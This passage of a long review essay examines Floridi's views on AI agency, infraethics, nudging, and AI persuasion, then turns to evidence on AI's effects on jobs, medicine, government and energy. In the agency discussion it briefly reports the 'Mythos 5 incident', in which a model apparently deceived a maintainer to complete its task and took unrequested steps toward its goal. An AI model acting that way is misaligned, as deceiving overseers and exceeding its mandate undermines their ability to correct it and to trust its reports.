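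Floridi also overstates his case in saying that we learn "nothing" about a process from its result. A result is evidence about the process behind it if some processes were very unlikely to produce it. A pupil who correctly solves a page of new equations has not memorised the answers, although she may have used an unusual method. In 2022 he dismissed belief in superintelligence as an irrefutable faith. His own claim that machines have "zero" intelligence is also irrefutable if no performance, however good, could count against it.

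Part of the disagreement is about words. Floridi says he has counted more than twenty definitions of intelligence, and he concedes that the debate is linguistic if thinking just means processing data effectively. If intelligence means solving unfamiliar problems, a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis has a good deal of it. But the proof is very little evidence of intelligence if that requires consciousness or making sense of one's life. Floridi's thesis is plausible only under the second definition, but he often writes as if it also held under the first.

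The difference matters in practice because in the same 2022 article he infers that "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded". He describes machines as "no cleverer than a toaster" and thinks the serious danger is that people will misuse them. But if successful action no longer requires intelligence, harmful action doesn't require it either. Fourie treats the Mythos 5 incident as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach the goals it was given. A model that deceives a maintainer to finish its task is dangerous whether or not it understands deception. Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence is a reason to take loss of control seriously, though he uses it to dismiss the problem.

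### Whether it is agency

Other critics accept much of what Floridi says about intelligence but doubt that AI systems are agents. Wong (2025) complains that Floridi and many others simply assume that artificial systems can act. According to PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm would prefer a definition of AI that leaves open whether AI systems are agents.

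In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier gives the most detailed reply to the 2023 article. She argues that ChatGPT doesn't produce a meaningful text by itself. Someone has to write a suitable prompt, judge the answer and ask for corrections, so the real agent is a partnership between a machine and an intelligent person. This described chatbots well in 2023. It also fits Alpöge's early work with Claude, but it fits the end of that work less well and hardly fits Mythos 5, which took many steps towards its goal that nobody had asked for.

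Van Lier also objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is so broad that it includes earthquakes. The first definition Floridi and Sanders gave does include them, but their three features rule them out, since an earthquake doesn't adapt. Van Lier herself requires that some things be "up to" an agent. She applies this test to self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system generates hypotheses and directs a robot to test them. These laboratories work independently, but only within limits their designers have set, so one could call them autonomous or just highly automated. She leaves open which they are. That question is better for a regulator than whether the laboratory thinks, because it leads to asking which decisions people have handed over.

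Enactivists set a much higher bar for agency, Fourie reports. They tie it to living systems, which maintain their own boundaries and have needs that follow from staying alive. On this view, current language models aren't agents. Fourie suggests that the law needn't wait for this debate to be settled, because legal agency is separate from moral agency. A corporation can sign contracts and be held liable for breaking them, and courts don't ask whether it has a mind. He thinks lawmakers could at least consider a similar status for individual AI systems, though he calls the idea controversial.

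*Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that agency arises from social interactions and isn't a property of any single system. It also points out that companies may gain from persuading the public that their models are agents, because blame can then pass from the company to an opaque neural network. Enveloping makes that excuse easier to resist. A robotaxi may count as an agent in Floridi's sense, but Waymo chose the streets, drew the map and decided how many people to keep on call, so Waymo should answer for it when the robotaxi blocks a junction.

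## Infrastructure and defaults that steer people's choices

Enveloping adapts an environment so a machine can succeed in it. Floridi also wants designers to adapt environments to make it easier for people and organisations to behave well. He calls the arrangements that do this infraethics, short for ethical infrastructure. His examples include trust, transparency, privacy and the rule of law.

### Good pipes and bad water

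The term "infraethics" comes from Floridi's *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2013), which describes it as a set of "moral enablers" that are neutral in themselves but can help or hinder both good and bad conduct. Mökander (2021), in *On the Limits of Design*, gives transparency and traceability as examples of values that designers could build into technology to increase trust. If a payment system records who sent every transfer, for example, the police can use the record to find a thief and return the money, but a government can also use it to find everyone who gave to an opposition party.

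In *Hyperhistory*, Floridi imagines a society made up entirely of Nazi fanatics who trust one another, compete fairly and even enjoy freedom of expression. Their excellent infraethics makes them better at pursuing terrible ends. He compares infraethics to pipes and moral values to the water they carry, because better pipes improve the flow without improving the water.

Floridi still thinks infraethics is needed, just as good water needs pipes that don't leak. People who mean well achieve little together if they can't trust what others tell them or can't find out who did what. He also thinks an arrangement with both good and bad uses can make one kind more likely than the other, and that designers should favour the good uses by combining infraethics with values such as civil rights.

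Floridi says little about how to make infrastructure favour good uses over bad ones. For the payment system, a legislature could require a court order before the police see a record, and make the operator delete old records. But a later government could repeal that requirement in a week, whereas it would need years to build up the records from nothing, which is a reason to collect less. Floridi's view allows this, since he accepts that withholding information can protect anonymity or make an evaluation fairer, provided that people adopt the secrecy openly and on purpose.

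### Harm that nobody intends

Infraethics also includes the rules a society uses to assign responsibility. These matter most when many harmless acts add up to harm. Suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet residential street to save them two minutes. One extra car makes no difference, but several thousand a day make the street dangerous for children. No driver has done anything wrong, and the app has given each of them good directions.

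Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that ethics usually overlooks such cases because it concentrates on intentions. Alice means to drive home and so does Bob, but it doesn't follow that either of them means to endanger children. He proposes to start from the harm instead and work backwards:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of people, organisations and programs that caused it.
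3. Treat every agent in the network as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended.
4. Correct the outcome, and repeat the process until the result is acceptable.

An agent that can show it played no part is released from responsibility. Floridi borrows the third step partly from strict liability, under which the operator of a nuclear plant, for example, must pay for damage even if it was not careless.

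In two cases, the Dutch Supreme Court assigned responsibility according to how easily each party could have ended the violation. In 1931, it considered a boat that moored alongside three others where three was the limit. It held only the fourth boat responsible, because moving the others would have been much harder. Dutch law also lets only two cyclists ride side by side, and in 1948 the court held all three cyclists in a row responsible, because any of them could easily have dropped back.

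Floridi's other model is back propagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks. It works backwards from an error in the output and adjusts the connections that produced it. The comparison is looser than he suggests, because back propagation adjusts each connection according to how much it affected the error, while his default makes everyone equally and fully responsible. The ruling on the boats is closer to back propagation than the ruling on the cyclists is.

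Floridi concedes that blaming people for what they didn't intend is sometimes unfair, but he argues that the purpose is to prevent harm rather than to punish, and that everyone must know the rule in advance and know that the others know it. Three cyclists can then keep an eye on one another in a way that thousands of drivers who never meet cannot. If each driver were fully responsible for the street, the careful ones would take a longer route to avoid it, while the careless ones would keep using it.

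Floridi recognises this problem, and also the risk that people will become too cautious to act. One of his remedies is to share responsibility in proportion to each agent's ability to avoid the harm. In the traffic example, most of the responsibility would fall on the company behind the app, which can protect the street by changing one setting. That is much more promising than appealing to drivers one at a time. But it gives designers a reason to steer people, who may not want to be steered.

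### The dilemma of toleration

In *Tolerant Paternalism*, Floridi (2015) discusses when such steering is acceptable. Suppose Alice disapproves of Bob's smoking and could forbid it in her house. She is tolerant if she lets him smoke, and paternalistic if she forbids it for the sake of his health and without his consent. She would like to respect his choice and protect him, but she apparently can't do both. Floridi calls this the dilemma of toleration and thinks that anyone in power faces it sooner or later.

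Floridi considers several solutions. Ethics by design builds a value into the environment by making some actions harder. A speed bump makes speeding harder, but it also slows down ambulances. Structural nudging makes an alternative easier, as when Alice offers Bob an electronic cigarette or a canteen puts the fruit first. Floridi objects that the better these methods work, the less they respect people's choices, because they rely on inertia and bias. Anyone can also use them. When New York taxis adopted card readers, the screen presented 20% as if it were the smallest possible tip, and passengers who wanted to give less had to spend time changing it.

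His solution is pro-ethical design, which makes people face a choice without choosing for them. For example, an office could require anyone applying for a driving licence to say whether she wants to be an organ donor, and issue the licence whatever she answers. This is tolerant because it leaves her free to choose, but also paternalistic because she never asked to face the question. Pro-ethical design is one kind of informational nudge. Such nudges, which also include coloured health labels on food, change what people know without changing their options.

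Another of his examples, the speed camera, fits less well. He says it only gives drivers information and lets them decide whether to speed, but a camera that leads to a fine also makes speeding more expensive.

### Three ways to ask for a user's chats

Suppose an AI company wants to train its next model on its users' conversations. It could set up the choice in three ways.

| Design | What happens if the user does nothing | Type of design |
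|---|---|---|
| Training is on, with a switch in the settings | The company trains on her chats | Structural nudge |
| Training is off, with a switch in the settings | The company doesn't train on her chats | Structural nudge |
| The service asks her before her first chat, with no answer selected | She can't start until she answers | Pro-ethical design |

Turning training on by default and turning it off by default are both nudges, but they aren't equally paternalistic. Floridi defines paternalism as aiming at the well-being of the person it overrides or of somebody else. A company is paternalistic in this sense if it turns training off to protect people who never open the settings, but not if it turns training on because it wants the data for itself.

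The question counts as pro-ethical design only if users get the same service whatever they answer and no answer is preselected. Offering a free month to those who agree would break the first condition. In August 2025 Anthropic told existing users of its consumer plans that, to keep using Claude, they would have to decide whether the company could train its models on their chats. The pop-up had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch that was already set to yes. It required a decision, as pro-ethical design does, but users who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to the training by default.

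Asking users whether a company may train on their chats has other weaknesses. Floridi admits that it can be unfair to make people choose when nobody could expect them to be well informed, and few users know what training on a chat involves. Users also write about people who haven't been asked, as when a woman types in her sister's diagnosis. Floridi accepts stronger measures where mistakes are severe or irreversible, such as a car that won't start unless it is in neutral. Training on a chat is hard to reverse, because a company can't easily remove a conversation from a model it has already trained. The best arrangement is probably to ask users, keep training off until they answer, and remove other people's details even if they agree.

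### How strongly these designs work

Floridi reports that 99% of people count as consenting to organ donation in Austria, where consent is the default, compared with 12% in Germany, where people have to sign up. The Austrian figure includes everyone who hasn't objected, and many of them may never have thought about it. He also cites a Dutch study in which a compulsory question produced at least as many registered donors as presumed consent did. That study compared responses to different scenarios, so it is weaker evidence than the results of an actual change in the law. Since July 2020 the Netherlands has combined the two methods, asking every adult and recording those who never reply as having no objection.

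Broader evidence on nudges is less impressive. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 440 results from over 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants. On average, nudged groups scored 0.43 standard deviations higher than control groups (d = 0.43), which would put the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of the control group. Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults, had larger effects than information or reminders.

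But researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked than of nudges that failed. Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with statistical models that allow for missing results. The average effect fell to d = 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. The data favoured no average effect for nudges that only inform people, and were inconclusive for structural nudges. Results also varied so much that some nudges may still work well.

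DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the problem by obtaining all the trials run by two large American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government bodies. Their sample covered 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

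These averages mostly concern letters, emails and labels, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a setting that few users ever look for. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) reports online experiments much closer to the case of the chats. About half the participants agreed to further contact from a website when they had to tick a box to accept, and nearly all did when they had to tick a box to refuse. Regulators should therefore be quite concerned about defaults for personal data and expect little from another warning label.

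### Hypersuasion

AI can also steer people by persuading them. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2024) calls AI's power to guide people's beliefs, emotions and actions "hypersuasion". His examples include recommender systems that choose people's news, films or even careers, and political campaigns that use deepfakes or tailor messages to each voter. He fears that hypersuasion will erode people's ability to decide for themselves and undermine democracy.

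There is good evidence that AI can change minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and asked again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

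AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

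Some of this influence is harmless. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Floridi's term covers both. Someone who changes her mind about housing policy after reading ten accurate facts from a chatbot hasn't lost any autonomy, but she has lost some if the chatbot invented the facts.

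Covert influence is the kind closest to what Floridi fears, but it had little effect in a recent experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

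Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence of such effects outside experiments, although any campaign can use the technology. Both findings are good reasons to doubt the more dramatic versions of Floridi's warning. But the experiment tested only one policy and one kind of chatbot, and it didn't test how recommender systems influence people by choosing which stories they see. A one-point shift could also still decide a close election if a popular chatbot pushed everybody the same way.

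Showing people a chatbot's instructions can limit how much its arguments persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any disclosure, and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, support rose by only 6.3 points.

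The plain label failed because it told people what they already knew. At least 98% of participants in every group realised they were talking to an AI chatbot. Yet the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act require companies to disclose this very fact. A duty to disclose a chatbot's purpose would fit Floridi's approach better, since it gives people something new to think about and leaves the decision to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a campaign could lie about its purpose, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the disclosures.

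### Who writes the question

A company that has to ask for consent still has a lot of power, because it decides whether to ask about training or about how long it keeps conversations, when to interrupt the user, and how to phrase the question. "Will you help improve our model for everyone?" and "May we use your private conversations?" could refer to the same practice but would probably get different answers. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse found that wording influenced consent separately from the default. Floridi says that people must make up their minds about a topic "selected by the designer of the choice architecture".

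McKenna similarly worries in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that persuasive AI could let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments" people use to discuss important issues. A company that both asks users a question and runs the chatbot they consult about how to answer it could influence them twice.

Floridi replies that pro-ethical design interferes only with people's ignorance. A designer who sets a default gets her preferred answer from everyone who isn't paying attention, but if she asks a neutral question, she has to accept whatever people say. A question is also easier to challenge than a default, because users, journalists and campaigners can see it and criticise its wording, while a switch in the settings may go unnoticed for years.

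This reply is convincing when the designer has no stake in the answer, as with a licensing office that asks about organ donation. It is much weaker for an AI company that wants the data. Someone other than the company should write the question, or at least test it. A regulator could require the company to use buttons of equal size and try several wordings on random groups of users. If rewording the question changes the share who say yes by twenty percentage points, the company doesn't yet know what its users want.

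## What AI has gained and cost in work, medicine, public services and energy

Someone deciding whether to share her chats with an AI company might reasonably ask what society gets from AI in return. Researchers have tried to measure this in work, medicine, public services and energy. Their results date quickly because the models of 2023 were much weaker than those of late 2026. The people who benefit from AI are also often not the ones it harms.

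### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave them an AI assistant that followed each chat and suggested replies. It introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, up from the 14% reported in the 2023 working paper. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software product management, customers also became more positive and fewer agents quit.

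New agents gained most. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents who had worked there for more than six months without it, probably because the software had learned from the conversations of successful agents and passed their habits on to beginners. Agents seem to have retained some of what they learned, since they still worked faster during outages than they had before using the assistant.

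The best agents became only a little faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. They had also supplied many of the examples that the software learned from, which helped their colleagues catch up with them. The employer gained from the first day, but Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond point out that workers generally aren't paid for providing such examples.

A newer experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba suggests that not every help desk will get the same result. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI improved how agents dealt with customers but didn't help them resolve more of the customers' problems, and that it disrupted top performers' work. The software company's agents handled long technical conversations, where a good suggestion may save more time.

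### Software development

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, got a very different result with programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

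The developers knew their code very well and worked to high standards, which left AI less room to help. The tools also dated from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers' mistaken beliefs are the more lasting finding, because much of the evidence about AI at work comes from asking people how much time they think they save.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The table shows how much longer or shorter tasks took when developers could use AI.

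| Experiment | Developers | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the numbers alone don't show that AI saved time. But METR thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that the experiment gave little evidence of how much.

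In a more careful survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers to estimate both how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median estimate was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher may get an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without it improving her project much.

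Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This speed-up of 1.8 times is relative to the older model, as nobody in the pilot worked without AI.

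AI companies may be gaining the most. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure.

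Most of these measurements concern programming, where the quality of work is relatively easy to judge. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Wages in Denmark

If AI makes workers more productive, it could raise their pay or put some of them out of a job. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for both effects in Denmark by linking survey responses to official records of earnings and hours. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI should affect early, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

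They found no effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to exclude an average effect larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or said it saved them a lot of time. Firms that encouraged staff to use AI didn't change how many people they employed or how many young people they hired.

Work did change in other ways. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied the chatbots and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, so employers got most of it. About 17% of users in workplaces that promoted AI also had new tasks, such as checking what a chatbot had written. Users who moved to better-paid occupations saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but there were too few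 to affect average earnings.

The records end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so a similar study of 2026 might have different results. People also chose whether to use chatbots, so the comparison is valid only if users and non-users were following the same trends beforehand. Still, two years of enthusiastic adoption had no visible effect on pay in the occupations where economists most expected one.

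### Young workers in the United States

The figures are more worrying for Americans at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. That gap was 15% in July 2025.

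Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The losses were largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. Starting salaries hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. Other economists have suggested several other causes. Iscenko and Millet (2026) show that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, when interest rates were rising. A hiring freeze affects the youngest people first because most of them don't yet have a job, so their employment would have fallen for a while even without chatbots.

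Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates don't explain why young people in exposed jobs did so much worse than others. In their August paper, the gap between the most and least exposed groups is still 18 percentage points after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked. But part of it comes from the reversal of a pandemic boom in exposed occupations, which accounts for about 13 of the 30 points they have lost since mid-2020 relative to the least exposed.

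The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9 points and becomes statistically weak. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) also reports that Lambert and Schindler could explain the fall in junior hiring by exposure to remote work, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with ADP's data.

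ADP's customers are not typical of the American economy either. In a large census survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, and possibly zero, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms and differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

The Danish study is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that AI caused the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young people in exposed occupations, but it was no worse at firms that had adopted chatbots than at firms that hadn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the adopters should have cut back more. American firms may have behaved differently, and all firms may have hired cautiously because they expected AI to improve, but both explanations are guesses so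 far.

None of this amounts to mass unemployment. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the mix of occupations in the United States was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Young people could still have lost jobs without changing that mix much, since they make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample. AI has plausibly kept some of them from getting a first job, though this is far from proven. If so, employers are saving on salaries now but risk a shortage of experienced staff in 2036, because people need entry-level jobs to gain that experience.

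### Breast screening

The best evidence of a benefit from AI in medicine comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each image a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to the usual double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported system detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

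Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

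ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction. That is too strong, since the difference comes to 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to test whether AI was no worse than two radiologists by more than a set margin, and it passed. For a health service with too few radiologists, that is already valuable, since it can get results at least about as good with much less of their time.

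Patients probably gain too when doctors find their cancers earlier, and the rate of false alarms hardly rose. Women treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them are worse off, but nobody can identify them individually. It will take many more years to find out whether fewer women die. The result comes from one country, one AI product and fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital elsewhere can't assume it will do as well.

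### Diagnosis and lost skills

Microsoft's results look more impressive but are further from clinical use. On 22 October 2026 the company published a study in *Science* in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI, the division that built the system, reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

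In a simulation, nobody has to calm a frightened patient, notice that she is limping or wait three days for a scan. A generalist would also normally send a very hard case to a specialist. The study is good evidence that AI can reason through a written case better than many doctors, but it did not measure outcomes for real patients.

Doctors who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The doctors used it for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one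 adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. A heavier workload might explain it, because the clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, and busy doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, and other things may have changed over the same months. Three months also seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill, so the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able.

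The software does help doctors find polyps while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi et al., 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. AI therefore benefits patients examined with it but may leave others worse off, including anyone who comes in when the system is down.

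The support agents, by contrast, kept working faster when their assistant failed. This may be because a suggested reply shows an agent what a good answer looks like, while a box around a growth means the doctor doesn't have to search for it. If so, the loss of skill depends on how the tool is designed as well as how often people use it. A hospital could regularly have its doctors work without AI and check their detection rates, which would at least reveal the problem before the AI breaks down.

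### AI assistants in government

Governments hope that AI will let them do more with the same staff. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, to 20,000 civil servants for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Such estimates can be very wrong, as METR's study of developers showed, and the trial had no comparison group without Copilot.

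The Department for Work and Pensions ran a better trial by also surveying staff without Copilot. It estimated that Copilot saved about 19 minutes a day, though this still relied on people's own accounts of their time. The Department for Business and Trade went further and observed staff doing particular tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than their colleagues, though the time saved on emails was tiny. Copilot users were slower at analysing data in Excel, and their results were worse. The department found no robust evidence that Copilot had made its staff more productive overall.

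Saving twenty minutes a day is worthwhile if civil servants spend the time answering the public, but if it comes in short gaps between meetings, it may only make their day slightly easier. Staff benefit either way, while taxpayers pay for the licence. The trials covered office work over a few months, so they don't show whether citizens eventually got faster or fairer decisions.

### Robodebt

Automation can save officials far more time when it takes over the decision itself. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Floridi cites as a failure of governance, did this without anything people would now call AI. Officials had previously treated a mismatch between a claimant's declared earnings and her tax records as a reason to investigate. The new system took her annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and treated the result as her earnings for each fortnight.

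Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight, and calculate that the government had overpaid her while she was out of work. She would get a letter asking her to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years before. If she couldn't, or if the letter went to an old address, the government would record a debt against her.

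The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion in this way from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. It later repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme, which was supposed to save A$4.7 billion, had a net cost of about A$565 million. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

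A more capable system might well have accounted for the fact that people don't earn the same amount every fortnight. But the scheme also shifted the work of checking from officials to claimants, who had less information, less time and more to lose. Better software would not correct that by itself, and officials who trust it more might check even less. The expected savings were included in the budget immediately, but it took years for the harm to come before a court.

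Robodebt shows that a trial of AI in public services should count the hours claimants spend as well as those staff save. Once claimants' time is counted, saving an official 26 minutes a day could easily result in a net loss of time. Automating welfare doesn't have to go wrong, though. The same kind of data matching could find people who are entitled to a payment but have never claimed it, and the state would then have to prove any mistake.

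### Electricity for data centres

AI's most visible physical demand is for electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, publishes the most widely used estimates. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. These figures cover all data centres, including many that store photographs or run websites. Electricity use by data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

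Most of the growth in global electricity demand still comes from sources other than data centres. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts total growth at 3% in 2025 and forecasts 3.6% in 2026, with industry, air conditioning and electric vehicles among the causes. Data centres added roughly 70 TWh in 2025, less than a tenth of the increase.

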